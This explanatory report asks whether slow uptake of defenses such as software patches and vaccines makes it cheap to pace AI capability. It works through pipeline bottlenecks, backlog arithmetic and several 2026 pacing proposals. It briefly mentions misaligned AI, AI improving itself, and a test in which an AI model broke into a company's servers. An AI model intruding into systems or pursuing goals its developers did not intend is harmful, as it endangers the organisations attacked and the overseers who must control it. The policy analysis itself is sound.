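# Does slow adoption of defenses make it cheap to delay AI capability?

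## The stages of a defense and the proposals to slow AI

Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which AI systems become more capable, without necessarily stopping it. In 2026 employees and chief executives of the leading AI companies began to call for pacing, or at least for the means to do it, largely because they feared that AI systems would soon design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them. But people also use AI to defend themselves against cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and misaligned AI (systems whose goals diverge from what their developers intended), and pacing could delay some of those defenses. If pacing delays a more capable AI by a year, how much protection do people lose in that year?

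The loss may be less than a full year's worth. When an AI model finds a flaw in a web server or proposes a vaccine, no one is protected yet. People still have to check the result, turn it into something usable, approve it, make it and put it in place, and those steps run at their own speeds. This process, from discovery or design to use, is the defense pipeline. Its upstream stages are finding and designing, which AI capability affects most directly. Its downstream stages are testing, approving, making and installing. Uptake is the downstream work of adopting a defense, whether by organizations, regulators or the public.

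### From a software flaw to an installed patch

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and software makers handle security flaws, publishes a standard account of the process. In its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a researcher discovers a flaw and reports it to the software's maker or to a third-party coordinator. An analyst confirms that the flaw is real and ranks it against the others waiting. The maker then develops a remedy, ideally a patch, which is a small change to the code. An earlier version of CERT/CC's list spells out the two remaining phases, in which the public learns of the flaw and its remedy, and whoever runs the software, such as a hospital's IT department or someone with an old phone, applies the remedy to live systems. Until they apply it, the flaw remains on their machines.

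AI enters at the first stage, discovery. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in other people's software. In this process, the models produce candidate flaws, and people triage these and confirm a flaw before anyone reports it. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* distinguishes findings that have been sent to a project's maintainer, findings the maintainer has acknowledged, and findings for which a patch has been added to the project's code. Models can also help to check reports and draft patches, so they can affect later stages too.

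### From a vaccine design to a dose

A vaccine takes longer and involves more people. Scientists first choose an antigen, the piece of a virus or bacterium the immune system will learn to recognize, and a way to get it into the body, such as a strand of messenger RNA. They test the candidate in animals for safety and an immune response. Trials in people usually follow in three phases. The first two, with dozens and then hundreds of volunteers, test safety and dose. The last, with thousands or tens of thousands, tests whether vaccinated people fall ill less often.

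A regulator then reviews the data. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can license the vaccine or, during a declared emergency, permit an unapproved one under an emergency use authorization. Manufacturers make the doses and check each batch, and clinics and pharmacies give them to people willing to take them.

Here AI capability matters most at the design stage, where a model can propose antigens, predict their shapes and rank the candidates before anyone makes one in a laboratory. It can also help at later stages, such as choosing trial sites or drafting regulatory documents. But some of the waiting is biological. Volunteers need weeks to develop immunity, and a trial of whether the vaccine prevents disease has to run until enough of them have been exposed to the disease.

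### Throughput, backlog and lead time

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each month researchers find 100 flaws in one company's software, its analysts can confirm 80, its engineers can patch 30, and its customers can install 50 patches. The pipeline's throughput, the number of defenses that reach use per month or year, is then 30 fixes a month. Patch-writing is the binding constraint, or bottleneck, which is the stage whose capacity limits how much the whole pipeline delivers. The 50 confirmed flaws left unpatched each month join a backlog of findings that have passed the upstream stages and are waiting for downstream capacity. After a year, the backlog holds 600 flaws.

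If a better AI model helps the researchers find 200 flaws a month, throughput stays at 30. If the model instead helps the engineers patch 70 a month, throughput rises to 50 and installation becomes the limiting stage. The effect of a more capable AI therefore depends on which stage it speeds up, and the limiting stage can change.

Lead time is how long one particular defense takes from start to use, and it behaves differently from throughput. A flaw that joins the back of that 600-item queue waits 20 months for an engineer, while one that the analysts rank as critical may skip the queue and be patched within days. When there is no queue, because everyone is working on a single urgent product, the lead time is roughly the sum of the stages. Suppose a vaccine needs one month for design, ten for testing, one for authorization and six for production and delivery (these numbers are also illustrative).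 An AI that cut design to a day would shorten the eighteen months by about one, even though design is not the slowest stage.

Real backlogs can be large. In an early update on Glasswing, its program with outside partners to use the model Mythos Preview for cyberdefense, Anthropic reported scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model found 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Reviewers had by then assessed 1,752 of those 6,202, or 28 percent. These figures describe the confirmation stage at a single moment, so they do not measure how fast reviewers were clearing the backlog or how many patches people had installed.

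### What the proposals would delay, and for how long

"Pacing" covers measures of very different strength. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes it from a pause, in which progress halts and later resumes. For Leicht, pacing means choosing to go faster when security and resilience are in good shape and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, defines the term more exactly in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). There it means controlling when developers in a particular country, or worldwide, build AIs that exceed a chosen level of capability, and a temporary pause counts as one way of doing so.

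The word "pacing" caught on with "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 28, 2026. It had 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies when Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories wrote that society may need the option to buy time, including time to develop security measures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing. They did not say how much time society would need, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that they were not asking any company to slow down yet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a similar reason for pacing that month. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported him saying that it might be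 necessary to leave time "for society to harden around some of these new capability levels".

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The essay proposes three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating standards and speed among democratic countries, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Training would continue throughout. The year or two is Amodei's estimate of how much time would help, and the essay does not derive it from a rule.

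On November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait, a commitment that Häggström (2026) reproduces and derides in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei said that this wait could grow over time, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

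A 60-day wait for a new model sets AI researchers back by less than 60 days, because they can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. But the rule applies to every later model too, so the delays add up. Lifland, generously assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Using the same AI Futures Project model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They point out that this is well short of an extra year or two. Both estimates come from one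 model, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide.

What a rule blocks matters as much as how long it lasts. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes lags that apply only inside AI companies from uniform lags, which also delay outside users. Amodei's waiting period restricts only the use of a new model to improve its successors. A hospital's security team and an attacker with an account could both have the new model on the day of release, but the next model would reach them later. A uniform lag would delay their access to the new model as well. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a wait of 10 days, perhaps rising to 90, on all internal use beyond safety testing. It includes an exception for defense that would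 let an auditor release one named version of a model early in an emergency to respond to a specific incident.

The AI Futures Project wants much more time. One of its options for domestic regulation would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least about nine months earlier. Another option, described in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would cap the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable at 15 percent. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period of runaway AI self-improvement, by a year. The freed computing power would go to safety research and to customers. In an example with a somewhat looser cap, the customers' share rises from 19 to 51 percent, so defenders could run more copies of existing models while they wait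 for better ones.

Larsen and Dean regard that year as time to set up something more durable, such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A. The project's *AI 2040* lays out this plan in a scenario where the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They delay superintelligence until 2040, whereas without decisive action by the two governments it would have come in 2030, according to the announcement of *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen spoke of spreading the development over "maybe a decade or so". The project recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen.

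| Proposal | What it restricts | Length of the restriction | Delay to more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet; a request for tools | None given | None given |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Pace of capability gains, through coordinated limits | None given | "An extra year or two" hoped for |
| Anthropic's own experiment | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | About 2 to 4 weeks (Lifland); 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
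| Amodei, November 2026 | The same, as a legal requirement | 60 to 90 days per model at first | About 2 to 5 months (Lifland); 126 days for a 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) |
| Larsen and Dean, November 2026 | Share of computing spent on raising capability | Open-ended | About a year |
| Plan A, AI Futures Project | Development of superintelligence, under a US–China deal | From 2029 | About ten years |

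The estimates in the last column are for different milestones, from automated AI research to superintelligence, so they are more useful as orders of magnitude than as a ranking.

### What "cheap for defense" means

A one-year delay in AI capability does little harm to defense if people lose little protection because of it. The loss is the total harm that defenses would have prevented without the delay but fail to prevent with it. If capability keeps rising, defenders stay a year behind where they would have been, so the loss keeps accumulating after the first year, until protection reaches the level it would have had without the delay.

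Counting the delayed patches or vaccines does not measure the harm of a delay, because a single patch for a widely used server program can matter more than hundreds of others. A vaccine for a new pathogen also prevents nothing unless the pathogen appears. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is a 1-in-50 chance of an outbreak during the delay, and that the missing vaccine would have saved 500,000 lives. The expected loss is then 10,000 lives, although in 49 cases out of 50 the delay would appear to do no harm. The expected loss also changes if the delay holds back attackers.

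Delaying AI has other harms and benefits, which are counted separately from its effect on defense. A delay would postpone cures for ordinary diseases, slow economic growth and perhaps let a country's rivals gain ground, but it would also allow time for public deliberation and better oversight. These effects could make a delay unwise even if it did little harm to defense, or worthwhile even if it did a lot.

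The benefits and losses from delay are harder to sort out for misaligned AI, because the proposals to slow AI are themselves meant as a defense against it. The alignment research that people do in the extra time counts as a benefit of the delay. But AI companies also plan to use AI to speed up safety research, so whatever a more capable model would have contributed to that research, had it arrived on time, counts as lost protection.

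## The case that a delay costs defenders little

In the example of the software company, doubling the number of flaws found did not raise the number of fixes, so delaying the doubling by a year would not lower it. The argument that delay does defenders little harm extends this reasoning to defense in general. Where slow adoption is the limit, more capable AI would mostly add to the defenses waiting to be adopted, and people would lose few working defenses by waiting for it.

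### The slowest stage sets the pace

The management theorist Eliyahu Goldratt based an approach to running factories, the theory of constraints, on this arithmetic. He presented it in *The Goal* (1984), a novel written with Jeff Cox about the manager of a failing plant that has bought robots. The robots make parts faster than before, but the plant ships no more finished products, and unfinished parts pile up in front of the machines that can't keep pace. Goldratt's rule is that the whole plant loses an hour whenever the bottleneck does, and that saving an hour anywhere else doesn't increase output.

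The rule follows from counting, provided that every item has to pass through every stage. Let c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ stand for the number of items that each stage can handle in a month. Over the long run nothing leaves the pipeline faster than the slowest stage lets it through, so

throughput = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ).

Defenses improve only as fast as their slowest step, so slowing a faster step has no effect unless it falls below that rate. This is the case that matters for pacing AI development. If researchers find ten flaws for every one that engineers fix, discovery could fall by 90 percent without reducing the number of fixes.

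Goldratt also advised managers to hold the other stages to the speed of the bottleneck, even if that left some machines idle, because extra output only adds to the pile of unfinished work. They should keep a stock of work in front of the bottleneck so that it never runs out, and focus on raising its capacity. Once they succeed, another stage becomes the limit and they start again. For defense, the equivalent advice would be to let discovery run no faster than uptake and to focus on uptake. But no one can redirect the researchers, software makers, regulators and hospitals in a defense pipeline the way Rogo can move workers between machines, so slowing one of them does not automatically speed up the others.

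### When a backlog makes a delay free

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers find 1,000 real flaws a month, engineers fix 100, and 5,000 are already waiting to be fixed. Suppose also that customers install every fix promptly. If the researchers stopped finding flaws, the engineers could keep fixing 100 a month from the backlog for 5,000 ÷ 100 = 50 months. During that time, customers would receive as many fixes as if the researchers had continued.

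| Months after discovery stops | Fixes delivered if discovery had continued | Backlog if discovery had continued | Fixes delivered without discovery | Backlog without discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 15,800 | 1,200 | 3,800 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 60 | 6,000 | 59,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

If the backlog holds B items and the downstream stages can handle d items a month, discovery can stop completely for B/d months without reducing the number of defenses deployed in that time. If discovery resumes before the backlog runs out, there is no later loss either, because the engineers always have work and the total number of fixes stays on the path it would have followed anyway. A year's delay therefore need not leave defenders permanently a year behind.

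Pacing is much gentler than a halt, since researchers would keep the models they have. Suppose those models go on producing u new items a month. During a delay of L months the downstream stages can use up dL items, while B + uL are available. The delay is free if

B + uL ≥ dL.

When u is smaller than d, better models can be delayed by up to B/(d − u) months before the engineers run out of flaws to fix. If the easy flaws ran out and existing models found only 50 a month, the backlog of 5,000 would last 100 months instead of 50. When u is at least as large as d, the engineers never run out. This is true in the original example, where existing models find 1,000 flaws a month, so better models could be delayed indefinitely without reducing the number of fixes.

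These results are sensitive to the values used for B and d. B should include only items that someone would still benefit from deploying. If four fifths of the 5,000 were false alarms or flaws in software that no one runs any more, the backlog would last ten months. It would also last ten months if the engineers learned to fix 500 a month. Anthropic's Glasswing figures show that backlogs of thousands of unreviewed candidates exist, but the size of a backlog alone isn't enough to tell how long engineers would have useful work.

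The calculation also gives every fix equal weight. If engineers fix the most severe flaws first, a better model can improve protection without raising the number of fixes, by finding worse flaws than those already waiting to be fixed. A delay therefore leaves defenders no worse off only if the flaws it leaves undiscovered are no more dangerous than the ones engineers fix in the meantime.

### How much a delay adds to one defense

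A pile of old vaccine designs may be useless against a pathogen that no one has seen before. For a single urgent product like this, what matters is lead time, and the relevant rule comes from computing. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share between them. If that part takes up a fraction p of the total running time and becomes s times faster, the whole program becomes

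1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. However large s grows, the gain never exceeds 1/(1 − p).

In the illustrative eighteen-month vaccine project, design takes one month, so p is 1/18. Even if design took no time, the whole project would be only about 6 percent faster (18/17 times as fast). Halving the ten months of testing would save five months and make the project about 38 percent faster.

Suppose that an AI capable of near-instant design arrives a year late. A vaccine project that starts during that year takes only about a month longer, because scientists can still design the vaccine in the old way. Amdahl's law thus gives a small loss where the backlog calculation gives none, though during an outbreak one month can mean many deaths. But if current tools could not produce a usable design, the project might have to wait for the better model, and the vaccine would be delayed by as much as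 the AI was.

### Why uptake might stay slow as AI improves

Neither formula shows which stage is slowest, or whether better AI would speed it up. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a general reason to expect slow uptake. They separate inventing AI methods from building products, from people and firms deciding to use them, and from the wider changes in organizations, norms and laws that follow. Each has its own speed limit. They expect the effects of AI to take decades even if methods improve arbitrarily fast, and they call the speed of that progress "not directly relevant to the question of impacts".

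Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is historical. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings and workforces around them. Other evidence comes from areas where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A major reason was safety, since it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave once people depend on it. Self-driving cars improved through trial and error, much as the program AlphaZero taught itself chess, but they took more than two decades rather than hours because engineers had to keep them from crashing as they learned.

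Some knowledge, such as whether a drug works, comes only from experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will or should let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly. Of their points, this one bears most directly on defense, because vaccine trials are experiments on people.

Their later essay, *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology* (2025), adds a reason why AI in particular would tend not to speed up the slowest stage. Earlier waves of technology have already sped up much of the work that computers can speed up. The work that remains slow is often held back by regulation or some other outside constraint, as with American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology. This argument is plausible for drug approval but less convincing for software patches, where the slow stage may itself be programming.

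Researchers disagree about how fast people are adopting AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had spread faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million people using leading systems every week. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to this comparison the year before. A chatbot costs far less than a computer did, and many people who try one use it rarely. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

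Both sides' figures measure how quickly people start using AI, so they are an imperfect guide to how quickly people adopt defenses that AI helps produce. A hospital can patch a flaw that an AI found, and a patient can take a vaccine that an AI designed, without either of them using AI. The slow spread of AI through the economy is evidence about the spread of these defenses only to the extent that the same obstacles, such as safety testing and institutional habit, delay both.

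The delay argument also requires uptake to stay slow as AI improves, not just to be slow today. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this "slow diffusion" position, which holds that approval, liability, organizational change and infrastructure will hold up adoption "regardless of capability level". It also describes the opposing view that highly capable systems might solve their own deployment problems. Narayanan and Kapoor side with slow diffusion because they think many limits on AI lie outside the technology, so improving its design can't remove them. But they concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself. Most of the pacing proposals aim to slow that development, so people would be invoking the thesis in the situation where it is least secure.

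### When faster discovery does harm

Extra findings don't just sit in a queue if the people who fix flaws also have to read the reports. They then reduce the number of flaws that get fixed. Suppose the volunteers who maintain a piece of free software have 1,000 hours a month between them, and spend one hour checking each report and eight hours on each fix (these figures are also invented). With 200 reports a month, they have 800 hours left and can fix 100 flaws. With 600 reports, they can fix 50. With 1,000, checking reports takes all their time and they can't fix any.

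Maintainers who stop reading reports, or read only a sample, may miss a critical flaw, because a report of one looks much like a mistaken report until somebody checks it. If checking reports takes time away from fixing flaws, holding back a tool that would triple the number of reports would increase the number of fixes, so the delay would help defenders.

Hospitals have had a version of this problem. Epic, which makes medical records software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in internal tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor recount that in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Its training data included whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics. In old records that practically reveals the diagnosis, but it doesn't help warn a physician who has not yet noticed anything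 wrong.

However, the tool wasted physicians' time because it was inaccurate, and a more capable AI may be more accurate. It might send fewer false reports, or attach a demonstration to each one that a maintainer can check in ten minutes. The volunteers would then spend 100 hours on 600 reports and have 900 left, enough for about 112 fixes instead of 50. Better AI changes both the number of reports and the time each one takes to check, so a delay helps the maintainers only if the number of reports would have grown faster than the checking time fell.

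### Moving effort from capability to uptake

A delay could also help defenders if people and computing power went into deploying defenses instead of making AI more capable. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose something similar. They want experts to specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks, and to set thresholds. If companies crossed a threshold, incentives would shift staff and computing power from that research to running existing models for customers, building new applications, making AI research safer, or making society more resilient. They argue that pacing research this way "need not slow the overall pace of innovation".

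They do not think the automation of AI research justifies such a step yet, and they warn against slowing AI lightly, because more advanced AI could bring new cures and faster growth. For now, they recommend preparation. Larsen and Dean's cap on research computing would work in a similar way.

In the running example, suppose that the extra effort lets engineers fix 130 flaws a month instead of 100. Customers would then be better off by 360 fixes after a year of delay. Engineers would not run out of flaws to fix, because the backlog of 5,000 would last more than three years even if discovery stopped. But the gain comes from the 30 extra fixes a month, and a government could pay for those without slowing anything, so a delay should get credit only for effort on adoption that would not have happened otherwise. The Institute for Progress recommends several such investments whether or not anyone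 paces AI, including a three-year program to find and patch flaws in open-source software, with free computing for the defenders of critical infrastructure, and standby factories for vaccines and drugs.

Freed resources also have to be the kind defenders need. An AI company that cuts back on research has spare chips and machine-learning engineers. The chips can run more copies of a model that drafts software patches, but they can't replace volunteers in clinical trials or the equipment that fills vials. According to the Institute for Progress, biological defenses are "relatively more bottlenecked by physical properties, such as manufacturing capacity". This supports the idea that design is not the limit in biology, but it also suggests that the spare engineers would be of limited use there.

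The claim that existing AI can speed up patching when companies devote more computing to it is in some tension with the argument that a delay does defenders little harm. If existing AI can do this, better AI could probably speed up patching too, and a delay would postpone that improvement. Both claims can be true only if the downstream work is short of people, money or computing time and doesn't much need smarter models. That may be so for routine patches that current models already write well but that no one has paid to produce.

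### Who holds which part of the argument

This report reconstructs the full argument from several sources. Goldratt's rule was about factories and Amdahl's was about computers, not defense against AI. Amodei wants to pace capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", which addresses what people would gain from a delay but not how much protection they would lose. Fist and colleagues come closest to saying that slowing AI research can do little harm, but only if the effort goes elsewhere.

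Narayanan and Kapoor accept that institutions limit how fast AI takes effect, but they oppose slowing AI to keep people safe. They warn that "restricting AI development could backfire", because defenders would lose powerful tools while determined attackers trained their own. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they explain that their argument about slow diffusion applies to jobs and the economy, not to misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for an organization to adopt anything. They would rather governments fund resilience, for example by rewarding people who report flaws in the software of schools and hospitals. They accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

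Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions are slow to adopt AI could still reach a conclusion they resist, that a delay would do defenders little harm. If slow institutions limit how much faster AI progress helps defense, they should also limit how much slower progress hurts it. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that security teams are not slow in this way, and they do point out that AI already helps these teams find flaws. But the disagreement is about what happens after the flaws are found.

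For a delay to be cheap in a particular field, the following premises have to be at least roughly true:

1. A downstream stage, such as approval or installation, limits how many defenses reach use.
2. More capable AI would do little to speed up that stage during the delay.
3. The backlog, together with what existing AI keeps adding to it, contains enough useful defenses to last until the delay ends.
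4. The defenses that better AI would have found or designed are worth no more than the ones people deploy in the meantime.
5. Emergencies do not remove the downstream limits and leave design as the slow stage.
6. Attackers do not pull ahead while defenders wait.
7. For the delay to help defenders outright, either extra findings would have cost reviewers more time than better AI saved them, or effort freed by pacing has to reach the stage that is short of it.

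## The case that a delay is costly even when uptake is slow

People who object to slowing AI on defensive grounds mostly argue about who has the best models. They say little about trials, patch queues or factories, so they do not directly answer the claim that slow uptake means a delay does little harm. Four other arguments would support their conclusion even where uptake is slow. If work on a defense starts later, it may also finish later. A defense that no one uses today may be badly needed in a crisis. A new discovery may be more urgent than anything already waiting, and the stage that limits defense may change during the delay.

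### Who argues that slowing AI would weaken defense

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (2026) that a pause "would take the technological lead out of defenders' hands". He was replying to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had written to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to ask for a pause, citing several tests in which AI models broke into real companies' systems. Londoño reasons that attackers can make up for a weaker model with more labor, so defenders stay ahead only while their own models keep improving. He thinks a well-staffed group with slightly weaker models might have managed the most serious of these break-ins, in which an OpenAI model got into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. But if labor can make up for a weaker model, defenders can use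 it too, and a well-staffed security team might have found the same weakness first.

Londoño's other example is from medicine, where researchers at Stanford used AI to help create viruses that attack bacteria. These viruses quickly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural virus. He writes that a pause would stop breakthroughs of this sort. That goes too far, because the researchers used AI that already existed, and they could keep using it during a pause on building better AI. Any treatment would still have to go through trials.

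The International Center for Law & Economics, a nonprofit research center, also promotes defensive AI, but its argument is more about uptake, or getting defenses to more people, than about the pace of development. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Kristian Stout (2026), one of its scholars, opposes export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He argues that a $200-a-month subscription to a leading model can't protect billions of devices, whereas cheap local models could check them for phishing and suspicious activity. Truth on the Market's *You Can't Export-Control the Future*, which the center also lists, calls for hardening the systems where people use AI. Slower progress at the frontier would not stop today's open models from spreading.

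Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is the best-known advocate of defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which aims to speed up technologies that protect more than they harm, without concentrating power. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) describes the harm from any delay to technology and growth as "hard to overstate". But if he became convinced that legal liability was too weak to contain dangerous AI, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred complacent ones. He would therefore accept a harsher measure than most pacing proposals contain, provided people used the time to prepare.

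Security professionals have objected to losing access to models they already had. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter in protest. The letter said the restrictions had "taken the best models away from defenders" (quoted in Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it when Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). But the letter also said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could reproduce the ability that had alarmed the White House. If so, defenders lost less than the quoted complaint implies.

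Microsoft (2026) published an open letter on open-weight models that similarly says defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, warns against rushed restrictions that "tie the hands of defenders", though he does not single out pacing. Both object to defenders having worse tools than attackers. A delay that applied to every developer would not create that gap by itself, but it might if some developers ignored it.

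Objections to a pause also apply only partly to pacing, because defenders would still get better models, just not as fast as self-improving AI might supply them. In the essay where he proposes the speed limit, Amodei writes that he expects AI to be "among our best tools" for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. He wants those tools somewhat later so that there is more time to make them safe.

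None of these writers examines what happens when a defense still has to pass through slow stages after the AI work on it is finished. The four arguments below start from the writers' shared premise that better AI brings better defenses. The numbers are invented unless they come from a named proposal.

### A late start means a late finish

The backlog calculation in the argument that delay does little harm leaves out defenses that are not yet in the backlog. Suppose only a better AI model could design a vaccine against a certain virus, and the vaccine then needs a 24-month trial. If the model can produce the design today, the trial ends at month 24. If the model arrives 12 months late, the trial ends at month 36. The vaccine is 12 months late even though the trial is by far the slowest stage, and a longer trial wouldn't change that. With a 60-month trial, the vaccine would be ready at month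 72 instead of month 60.

Scientists can often design the vaccine without the better model, only more slowly. Say that design takes *a* months with the new model and *b* months with existing tools, and that the model arrives *L* months late. Scientists can start at once with the old tools or wait for the new ones, so they finish the design at month *b* or month *L* + *a*, whichever comes first. The delay therefore sets the vaccine back by

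the smaller of *L* and *b* − *a*.

| Design time with existing tools | Trial ends if the model is on time | Trial ends if the model is 12 months late | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Month 24 | Month 25 | 1 month |
| 6 months | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| 30 months | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months |
| Existing tools can't do it | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months |

In the table, design with the new model takes no time. The vaccine in the earlier Amdahl's law example belongs in the top row. Critics of a delay have to show that many valuable defenses are like those in the bottom two rows, which better AI would make possible or bring forward by years.

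Organizations also need time to learn how to use a new tool. David Mussington, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, argues in SC Media's *The deferral trap* that waiting leaves institutions under attack worse off, because their staff learn to supervise AI only by using it, and attackers keep improving in the meantime. He is criticizing institutions that put off adopting AI they could already have, so his remedy is faster uptake. But delaying a new model also delays this learning. If a power company needs two years to train people to oversee a new kind of model, and the model arrives a year late, the company will finish training them a year late.

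Supporters of a delay can answer that something other than the design may be holding up the trial. Suppose the vaccine's sponsor needs nine months to raise money and sign up hospitals. If the sponsor can do this before anyone has a design, the trial starts at month 9 with the model on time and at month 12 with the model late, so the loss is three months. But if investors want to see a design before they pay, the nine months start only when the design is ready. The trial then ends at month 33 with the model on time and at month 45 with the model late, so the full year is lost. Governments could shorten the loss by setting up trial networks ready to test any promising vaccine.

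Supporters of a delay have a stronger reply to the learning problem, that institutions are nowhere near finished with the models they have. The novelist Robin Sloan, writing in support of a march to stop the AI race, credits Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, with the point that businesses and researchers would need decades to absorb existing models even if development stopped today. Sloan takes this as a reason to slow down and make sense of them. A power company that spends the extra year learning to supervise current models would probably find much of that skill useful with the next one. However, even decades of useful work with today's models would not produce a vaccine that those models can't design.

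Misaligned AI is a special case because researchers can study some kinds of misbehavior only in models capable of it. Delaying those models delays part of the research by the same amount, but it also delays the misbehavior. Researchers need enough time between the first model that shows a problem and the first model in which the problem is dangerous, and slower progress lengthens that time.

### Defenses that sit unused until a crisis

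A stockpiled vaccine prevents no illness in an ordinary year, but it is valuable because people may suddenly want it, as they wanted vaccines in the COVID-19 pandemic. Slow uptake in normal times is therefore weak evidence that delaying AI capability does little harm. The delay leaves defenses less ready when a crisis comes. A defense may have been designed, for example, but not yet tested, approved or stockpiled.

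In the example of the 24-month trial, the year's delay opens a gap between month 24 and month 36. If an outbreak starts before month 24, the vaccine is unfinished either way, and if it starts after month 36, the vaccine is finished either way. The delay makes the difference between a ready vaccine and an unready one only if the outbreak starts in the gap. This gives a simple formula:

expected loss = yearly chance of a crisis × length of the delay in years × harm that the ready defense would avert.

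Suppose the chance of an outbreak is 3 percent a year and a ready vaccine would save one million lives. A one-year delay then adds 0.03 × 1 × 1,000,000 = 30,000 expected deaths. A delay of 75 days, the midpoint of the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed speed limit, adds 0.03 × (75/365) × 1,000,000, or about 6,200.

The same assumptions give a rough sense of scale for other delays, including one already under way. Michael Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic has put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks.

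| Delay | Days | Expected deaths at 3% a year and one million lives |
|---|---|---|
| Gould and Bostock's estimate for a 14-day wait per model | 37 | 3,000 |
| Anthropic's postponed pretraining, at minimum | 42 | 3,500 |
| A single wait of 75 days | 75 | 6,200 |
| Gould and Bostock's estimate for a 60-day wait per model | 126 | 10,400 |
| One year | 365 | 30,000 |

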